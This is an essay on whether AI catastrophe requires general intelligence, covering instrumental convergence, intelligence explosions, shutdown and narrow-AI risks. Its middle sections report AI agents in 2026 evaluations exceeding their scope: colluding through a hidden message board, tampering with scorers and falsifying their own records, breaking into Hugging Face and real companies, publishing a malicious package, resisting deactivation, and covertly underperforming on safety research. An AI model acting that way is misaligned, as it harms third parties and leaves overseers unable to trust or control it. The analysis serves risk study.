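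The behaviour doesn't require an instinct, as Russell said, but LeCun was right that it isn't inevitable. Whether *q* and *c* will be large enough in practice remains in dispute. A vacuum that attacked its owner would certainly fail, but an agent that could act unnoticed, or persuade people that nothing was wrong, would face a smaller *q*. A penalty works only for the harms it covers. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective, while commercial pressure pushes companies to release systems before they are safe enough.

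LeCun also noted that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of tasks with a natural end, and it's a good argument for giving AI systems such tasks. The dirt-collecting agent's task has no natural end, because another kilogram always raises its score. Facebook had also pursued an open-ended objective, maximising clicks. LeCun mentioned that it had stopped doing so several years earlier, as evidence that companies can change objectives that go wrong. Russell replied that it showed a competent company choosing the wrong objective for a system that reached billions of people. Both were right, but Facebook's software had no way to oppose the change.

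Bostrom argues that some means would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Recent philosophical criticism focuses on this inference. Thorstad separates the two claims and adds a third that the argument needs, which is that agents will pursue such means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no chance of getting caught, because those goals also include other people's welfare and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals but set back its goals as a whole.

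So the office agent won't commit fraud to get more dirt if it also gives enough weight to honesty. Instrumental convergence therefore establishes the danger only when combined with the earlier claim that the agent's goals will lack something important.

Some researchers have tried to put Omohundro's argument on a mathematical basis. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attempted this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, and most later work builds on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In a simplified case, suppose an agent can end up in any of four situations, one of which is being shut down, and rank the four in a random order. Shutdown comes first in only a quarter of the possible orders, so under most rankings the agent does better to avoid it. The theorem generalises this by showing that actions that keep more options open are best under at least as many ways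 of assigning rewards as actions that close options off.

Thorstad objects that nobody assigns an AI's goals at random. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but we learn very little from this about how close the person came to being one. Thorstad also parodies the argument by replacing the single "off" state with a large set of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. The same theorem then implies that most agents would choose to enter those states. If a sensible agent would treat them as equivalent to being off, counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

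The parody doesn't affect the coffee robot, whose goal is fixed and whose calculation involves no counting of states.

Other philosophers accept a weaker version of the thesis. Dmitri Gallow, whose work *The Veto Variable* summarises, concludes that agents with random desires would have only a bias towards keeping their desires and their options. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim about power has some truth but may be of little use for prediction, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

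 That exception is important for the comparison with the vacuum, because only a system with very broad abilities could have such a chance.

### What broad ability adds

An agent that knows accountancy, programming and office politics can combine these skills. It might find a gap in the purchasing rules, write software to exploit it and draft an explanation to reassure the finance department. Three narrow programs with the same skills would need a person to connect them, and that person might object.

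A general system can also take over many roles at once, which is why Gubrud thought it could remove the human limits on war. The same reasoning applies to government. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating key state functions could reduce the human support that a human leader or a machine would need to seize power.

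An AI agent is also easier to copy than a robot vacuum, because a new copy needs only a computer to run on, while a new vacuum has to be manufactured. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at AI research, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming running costs similar to today's. Copies of the same agent would share its flaws, so an error that one careless employee might make could occur in every copy at once.

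Russell calls the general worry the "gorilla problem". Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes him as saying that human intelligence gives humans control over other species, and that gorillas' ancestors accidentally gave rise to the human line. Gorillas now depend on human decisions.

Many critics doubt that intelligence turns into power so readily. Zador and LeCun observe that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. In the 2019 exchange, LeCun added that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, which needs hardware and energy that people can attack. He also noted that a virus can kill a person despite having no intelligence. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains and companies must follow regulations.

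These are good reasons to doubt that a brilliant program on an isolated computer could conquer anything, and the gorilla comparison doesn't suggest that it could. A single human in a forest has little power over gorillas. People came to dominate other species by working in large numbers and building on what earlier generations had learned. The comparison fits millions of cooperating copies of an AI, with bank accounts and laboratory contracts, much better than one very clever machine. How much power an AI could gain therefore depends heavily on what people connect it to.

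LeCun also suggested building a second machine solely to neutralise a dangerous one. He argued that, given similar computing power, the second machine would always win because specialised machines beat general ones. That is true in chess, where both sides are limited to the same game. But an agent that could choose between hacking, bribery and persuasion would force its guardian to defend against all three, so the guardian would need to be fairly general too.

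### Good's intelligence explosion

A general system that can do AI research could improve all its other abilities. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement.

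Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument depends on only one, designing machines. An earlier version from 1959, quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), requires only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. A robot vacuum or a chess engine can't do that, however well it does its own job. AI research combines programming, mathematics, planning experiments and judging the results, so a system that could do all of it would already be broad, even if it couldn't do some other jobs, such as running a restaurant.

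Good was more hopeful than the people who now cite the argument. Good opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine soon, and wrongly expected one within the twentieth century.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how economists model the process. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and the number of computers is constant, the amount of AI research labour grows in proportion to *A*, and the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much progress additional researchers contribute, given that they partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When λ is larger than β, the power is above 1 and progress keeps accelerating.

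Chan and colleagues report estimates of this balance from three areas of AI research. On their scale, anything above 1 means acceleration, and the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If those values held after full automation and no other obstacles arose, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. The data are limited, and Chan and colleagues list several possible obstacles, such as tasks that resist automation or a shortage of computing power for experiments.

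Ord identifies another limit in the time each round of improvement takes. In the simplest model, capability rises towards infinity at a definite date, but Ord shows that this requires the time per round to shrink towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every round needed a three-month run, there could be only four rounds a year, and doubling capability in each would mean a sixteenfold gain. That would be extremely fast, but it would be steady exponential growth rather than a rise to infinity at a definite date. Developers can shorten the rounds by improving a model after its main training, though nobody knows by how much.

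*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues against Good's idea that six decades have produced no evidence for it, because no system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement and humans control every stage of training. The point about human control has weakened since. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, AI did 26% of its research and development work under only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues still judge that the gains have not reached the level an intelligence explosion would need.

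The five-premise argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since slower progress could also produce systems that people can't control. But faster progress would make problems harder to correct. Ord notes that larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from moderately powerful ones, and that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

### The off switch

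The natural response to a misbehaving machine is to turn it off. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing considered this. Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humans should feel greatly humbled as a species. Elsewhere that year, he said he expected machines to take control eventually.

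An off switch works on a robot vacuum because the vacuum is in one place, its owner can see what it is doing, and it can't stop the owner from pressing the switch. A switch also works on an agent that runs only on its owner's computers, provided that somebody notices the problem in time. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, doubted that people would always be quick enough. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he compared them to a driver who hits a wall before being able to react.

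The office agent could be harder to stop if it had copied itself to rented computers, or if the building depended on it for heating and security. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) notes that agents have resisted deactivation in adversarial tests. An agent could also avoid correction without openly resisting, if it hid the problem and its reports looked good enough.

LeCun expected AI to be easier to correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly and retrain it when it misbehaves. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that trainers can penalise only the misbehaviour they see. If seeking power often leads to results that they reward, penalising the visible cases may teach a system to seek power discreetly.

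Russell proposes that researchers stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine that is uncertain what people want has a reason to avoid drastic actions and leave alone anything whose value is unclear. In the coffee example, the robot would treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it was doing something wrong. Russell presented this as a change in how researchers build AI, so it offers little protection from systems built in the usual way.

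LeCun also suggested using AI systems to set the objectives of other, equally powerful ones. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and warn that people who do less of the research themselves may lose the expertise to find faults. Good had seen a version of this problem. Good wrote, in a line quoted in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But people could trust its advice about control only if it was already docile.

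## What have AI agents already done outside their instructions?

Until recently, the evidence for the argument from generality came mostly from thought experiments and toy simulations. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. The agents used many different methods to pursue their tasks, and went well past the limits their developers intended. There is much less evidence that any of them sought more power than the task seemed to require.

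### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores AI systems on a fixed set of hacking tasks. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. An agent stuck on one of these found that it could leave messages for other agents in an internal service that supplied them with software. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200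 agents had used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without using the weakness. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check how the flags were obtained. But the agents had read the benchmark's published paper, and their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to make that check and fail them for cheating. So they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, by swapping the target programs for easier ones, tampering with the scorer and falsifying the records of their own actions.

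The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. Most of the agents that joined were trying to find out how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found and shared login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. About 700 agents eventually took part. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data.

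Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then broke further into OpenAI's own systems and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert led staff to investigate. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI blames the models' tendency to cheat for higher scores, persist with tasks that seem impossible, communicate without permission and adopt one another's goals. It also admits that the tests ran without the safeguards it applies to its products. In later experiments, ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness made the models less likely to break into infrastructure, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more.

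The agents understood what OpenAI had asked for. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but concluded, "We should continue," because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few agents refused to join. One vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering, although the same agent had found the stolen credentials and a way into Hugging Face's servers. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it tried to.

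METR's findings have important limits. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR did not notice Sol lying but could not rule it out.

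### Claude, Gemini and Meta's model

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and added a fourth incident in September. Each incident began with an exercise in which a Claude model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left a connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

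| Model | What it did beyond the exercise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort the task | Anthropic found the case months later and has assessed it only briefly |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | It took credentials and several hundred rows of data, and didn't stop when it recognised that the company was real |
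| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Looked for other targets when its own shut down, and broke into unrelated systems | It stopped after recognising a real company |

In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to have mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. By September it no longer accepted that explanation, mainly because of experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% of them as real in its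 written reasoning.

The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model stated that it was, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%. With or without this evidence, the model went ahead in about 45% of replays. Only telling it outright that it had reached the public internet reliably stopped it from taking its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

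The internal research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, also looked less impressive when researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company. It stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. But when they gave it an explicit way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within a few steps of losing its original target. The lack of an acceptable way to give up was apparently part of the problem.

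Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in these incidents. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it has agreed to give METR broad access for an independent investigation.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. A Meta model hacked into another company during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

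### How well the incidents fit the argument

The best-supported premise is that a capable agent finds ways to meet its goal that nobody intended. OpenAI's agents were explicitly told to use only the specified weakness, and they understood this well enough to spend days hiding that they had ignored it. Thorstad was reassured when GPT-4o refused a murderous plan to cure cancer, arguing that such models understand what people mean. The Hugging Face agents often understood what people meant too, but most of them carried on anyway. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. This supports the worry that a system can learn to take steps it recognises as wrong when they score well.

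The incidents also show how a broad range of abilities helps agents get past obstacles. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried and failed to find money to pay for a number, and eventually found a free email service that the software library accepted. OpenAI's agents read a research paper, divided up the work and recruited volunteers for risky experiments. In both cases, a program that could only find weaknesses in software would have got stuck much earlier.

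Agents also gathered resources that would be useful for many purposes, much as instrumental convergence predicts. METR had an AI classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and tools for the group.

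None of this amounts to a lasting aim to gain power. The agents did most of it because of the scorer, and one that coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once others found no link to their tasks there, though its run ended soon afterwards. Some agents gave up their chance of success so that the others could learn from the result. One that expected to fail anyway reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

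This behaviour doesn't quite fit the example of Omohundro's chess robot, which protects itself so that it can keep playing. The usual argument is about one agent with a fixed goal, but these agents took on goals from strangers on a message board. That is little reassurance to anyone worried about control, because a group can pursue a goal for longer than any of its members. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so there is little evidence about their wider aims.

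People regained control, but slowly. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the staff who handled a security incident in early July didn't grasp its importance. They happened to erase the board while repairing the software service, and agents built a new one within days. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's own alert. Revoking credentials and stopping runs still worked, so the incidents are better evidence that people detect problems late than that they can't stop the machines.

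### Were these just badly run tests?

Ross McKerchar's article for the security firm Sophos, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, describes the OpenAI case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Constellation Research's commentary, *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, adds that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. Both points are largely right. These were hacking exercises run without the usual safeguards, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent would break into a company during a routine task such as payroll.

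Better containment would have prevented the damage, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents were disposed to do. OpenAI's agents also broke out through previously unknown security flaws, not through a connection somebody had left open. In a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A misconfiguration can't explain that case, because the testers had given it access deliberately, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

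The simulation is only a partial excuse for Claude, though a better one than for OpenAI's agents, which wrote plainly that Hugging Face was a real third party. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed, without checking, that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that clearer instructions would have helped.

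Software also exceeded its author's intentions long before anyone built a general system. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He meant it to spread quietly, but it infected the same machines repeatedly and severely slowed thousands of them, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. This was arguably more disruptive than anything the agents of 2026 did in these tests, so software doesn't have to be general AI to spread out of control or cause damage.

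Morris's worm could break in only in the few ways Morris had written, and administrators could stop it by closing them. The AI agents looked for other ways past an obstacle, so defenders can't list in advance everything such a system will try. Mythos 5 tried one email provider after another until it found one that worked, and when Hugging Face rejected some of OpenAI's agents as bots, they looked for ways round the block.

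The damage in 2026 was small, but future damage may be greater. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei, who wants companies to slow down, worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is speculative, and defenders will also have better AI. But his claim that a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe is hard to dispute, because the agents' restraint did little to limit the harm in July.

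It is less clear that the flaws will persist as abilities grow. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But newer models don't always behave better. Of the incidents it studied in depth, Anthropic was most concerned by the one involving Mythos 5, although Opus 4.7 was the older model. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and didn't disclose its worse work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

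## Can narrow systems cause a catastrophe too?

The harm a system can do depends on what people connect it to as well as on how many things it can do. The worm that Robert Morris released in 1988 could do little except copy itself, but it still slowed thousands of computers. A thermostat wired to launch nuclear missiles at a certain temperature would be far more dangerous than a brilliant chatbot with no access to other systems.

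The strongest reason to doubt that disaster requires general intelligence is that people can give dangerous means to a narrow system. The argument from generality explains how an agent might acquire those means for itself, but a narrow system that is given them needs only one dangerous ability, plus either somebody who wants to misuse it or a situation in which nobody can intervene in time. How far a narrow system could get without people depends on who supplies the goal, who does the planning and what limits the damage.

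### A drug-discovery model turned towards poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses software called MegaSyn to propose molecules that might become medicines. The software scores each candidate, and predicted toxicity normally lowers the score. For a talk at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead. The software proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic than an existing nerve agent. The researchers published a warning about the result in 2022.

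The researchers chose the goal. The model searched through possible molecules but did not plan how to obtain ingredients, produce a substance or use it on anyone. The test caused no damage because the team made none of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computer-aided drug design, points out that the test therefore showed how easily people can redirect such a model, but not that its new molecules are really that toxic.

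Some specialists thought the alarm was premature. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already has enough such weapons. This is a good objection, because a longer list of poisons helps an attacker very little if the hard part is making and delivering one.

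### Biological design tools

Specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, are a more serious worry because a pathogen, unlike a chemical weapon, can spread from person to person. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools. They rated 13 "red", meaning high concern, and 15 "amber", according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 61.5% of the red tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. It also cites a survey of 375 biological tools that found any safeguards in only 3%.

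These ratings measure what a tool could contribute to misuse, not how likely an attack is. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI and bioweapons, said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

The most striking result so far is a set of working viruses that researchers designed with AI, which infect bacteria, not people. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that the developers of Evo 2, one of the models involved, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and that the model did poorly when they tested it on proteins from human viruses. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (October 2026), by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, reports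 that only about 5% of the designs were viable, and that the viable ones were all at least 92% identical to a known virus. Turning a design into a virus also took a lot of skilled work by hand, so the article rules out a rogue agent ordering one with hardly anyone knowing.

According to the article, though, success rates should improve, and specialised tools matter more for biological design than the leading chatbots do. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, likewise argues that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots. At a meeting reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants stressed that general models bring biological knowledge to more people, while others thought specialised tools might raise the limit on what experts can do. If engineering the worst pandemics would take an expert, narrow AI may be more worrying here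 than general AI.

That comparison is getting harder to make, because general agents can now operate the narrow tools. The tool supplies the design, and the agent does some of the planning that would otherwise need a trained person. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop leading models, warns that the combination may create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone, and that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into a tool.

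The evidence on how much this helps beginners is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which general models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. War on the Rocks describes a laboratory trial in which more than a hundred students and others tried tasks resembling part of the work. Those with access to language models did no better overall than those with only the internet.

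### The flash crash and nuclear false alarms

Narrow programs can also do damage that nobody wants. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, leaving the Dow Jones index down about 9% on the day at its lowest point, and then mostly recovered. Federal regulators concluded that a mutual fund company triggered the plunge by selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are agreements to trade at a set price on a later date. The company had set its program to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster.

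People had given each program its goal, and none planned a crash. A fixed rule stopped the fall. The Chicago exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, buyers came back, and prices began to rise. Exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most absurd prices, including some at a cent a share.

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, so a false alarm from a warning system could lead to a catastrophe. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm. Four years earlier, computers at the US air defence command had displayed a massive Soviet attack after data from a simulation got into the live system. Officers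 checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles.

Neither warning system controlled any weapons. Governments had decided to retaliate if attacked, and military staff had drawn up the war plans. There was no damage because officers had enough time and authority to doubt the machines. If a government had connected the same sensors directly to its missiles, a program much simpler than a chess engine could have started a nuclear war. People would still have done the planning, by building the missiles, choosing the targets and removing the officers from the process.

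### Weapons that choose their targets

Autonomous weapons take a person out of a smaller decision of the same kind. With an ordinary armed drone, an operator picks the target and decides to fire. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, as summarised by the newspaper Al Bayan, a person activates an autonomous weapon, but the weapon then selects and attacks the specific target. The person may know the type of target without knowing whom the weapon will hit or when.

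An autonomous weapon needs only to navigate and recognise objects. Armed forces have already used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to campaigners cited in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Commanders supply the goal and do most of the planning. Range, ammunition and the number of weapons limit the damage, but a small group could launch thousands of drones if each no longer needed an operator. Mark Gubrud's old worry that machines would remove the human limits on war applies even to weapons without general intelligence.

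On 21 November 2026, countries meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for these weapons, with a text due by 2028. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The 128 members of the weapons convention decide by consensus, so they left open whether the rules will be binding. They also haven't committed to banning any type of weapon.

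The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those with unpredictable effects. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on what they target and on where and how long they operate, along with an effective way to deactivate them. Such limits suit a narrow weapon because its designers know roughly what it can do.

### Three claims about narrow AI

People who say that narrow AI is dangerous too may mean any of three things:

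- It can kill many people.
- It can help people cause an existential catastrophe.
- It can cause an existential catastrophe by itself.

It seems clear that narrow AI can kill many people, although it did not do so in any of these cases. Drones that choose their targets already exist, and a government could use very old technology to connect a warning system to its missiles.

Narrow AI could plausibly help people cause an existential catastrophe, but this is harder to establish, because the survivors of an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might eventually rebuild. This possibility is the closest to the fear of human misuse. When Quinnipiac made Americans compare that fear with the fear of autonomous AI, more chose human misuse.

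The cases give almost no support to the idea that narrow AI could cause such a catastrophe by itself. People supplied the goals every time and did nearly all the planning, and a person or a fixed rule was enough to prevent or stop the harm. When Hugging Face blocked OpenAI's agents, they looked for ways around the block, but the fund company's trading program could not look for another exchange during the five-second pause. A narrow system could destroy humanity unaided only if it acted too fast for anyone to respond, or if people had already put the means under its control. In the second case, whether the system did it "by itself" depends partly on how the phrase is defined.

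### Power without general intelligence

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI could threaten human existence without being AGI. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if people could not then stop or reverse the change even if everyone agreed to try. Such a system could be narrow, have no goals of its own or consist of many separate programs.

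They suggest several abilities that might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A system might outdo the world's scientists and engineers at independent research, copy itself too quickly for people to respond, or manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. They compare a system that copies itself rapidly to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system. LeCun used much the same fact to argue that intelligence doesn't bring power, but it also implies that something can be deadly without being intelligent.

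Critch and Krueger then argue that most such transformations would be fatal. Humans need oxygen, water, complex food and particular ranges of temperature, air pressure and radiation, whereas machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. They compare the conditions an arbitrary prepotent AI would create to those on an arbitrary planet, where people would almost certainly die. Thorstad's objection to arguments about random goals applies here too, because nobody picks an AI at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much care developers take, and they don't claim that extinction is likely.

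The definition shows that general intelligence isn't logically necessary, but the examples are less convincing as narrow systems. A machine that outdid all scientists would have most of the abilities of an AGI, and one that could persuade whole nations to surrender would need to know a great deal about people and politics. Rapid copying is the most convincing example, but a physical machine that copied itself would have to mine, refine and manufacture its own parts, and software copies need computers that people keep running. A biological virus has neither problem because its host supplies everything it needs, but a narrow AI that designed one would still need people to make and release it.

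### Catastrophe by accumulation

The argument so far has assumed a single disaster with an identifiable cause. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" view, in which an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the alternative "accumulative" view, smaller harms from AI build up and interact over years. They weaken economies and political institutions until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

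Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative view with a story set in 2040. Fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals have used hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. A population that distrusts all information, for example, will find it harder to agree on a response to unemployment.

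The view gives people who care about present harms and people who fear extinction a reason to work on some of the same problems. It also makes AGI less central to the risk, because a system that spreads propaganda or tracks faces can be narrow. Kasirzadeh says the argument holds for narrower systems with extreme, uncontrollable abilities as well as for AGI. The story supports this less clearly, since its world has many AI agents and assistants, some of which would be fairly general.

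The accumulative view's weak point is the final, irreversible collapse. In the flash crash, small automated actions amplified one another, but the market recovered within the hour. Societies have also recovered from wars, plagues and depressions, often slowly. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and leaves it to others to determine how much damage would make recovery impossible. Without some estimate of that threshold, the accumulative view describes a possible route to existential catastrophe but gives little idea of how likely it is.

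### AI as normal technology

If the damage depends so much on what people connect a system to and whether they can stop it, perhaps intelligence is the wrong thing to worry about. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), come close to this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is not like a separate species. They still think AI is important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They offer the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

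They argue that new methods take a long time to become useful products, and that organisations take even longer to adapt to those products, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. A model's test results are therefore a poor guide to how much power people will give it. They expect that a system will have to do minor jobs well before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a machine that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. To prevent misuse, they would rely mainly on later defences, such as email filters, because a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email could be marketing or fraud. War on the Rocks similarly considers the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses to be the main defence against AI-designed ones.

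The trading and nuclear cases fit this view well, because a pause rule or a sceptical officer within an institution prevented something worse. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. According to oliviahelens's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. But if it didn't, spending years waiting for institutions to adapt could be very harmful.

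Oliviahelens concedes that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but thinks AI might do more than any earlier technology to change what it means to be human. Another reply, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, doubts that "normal" is the right word for what Narayanan seems to expect, which is gradual progress over a few decades towards systems like AGI that could replace people in much of their work. This objection seems right, but it doesn't address the claim about institutions.

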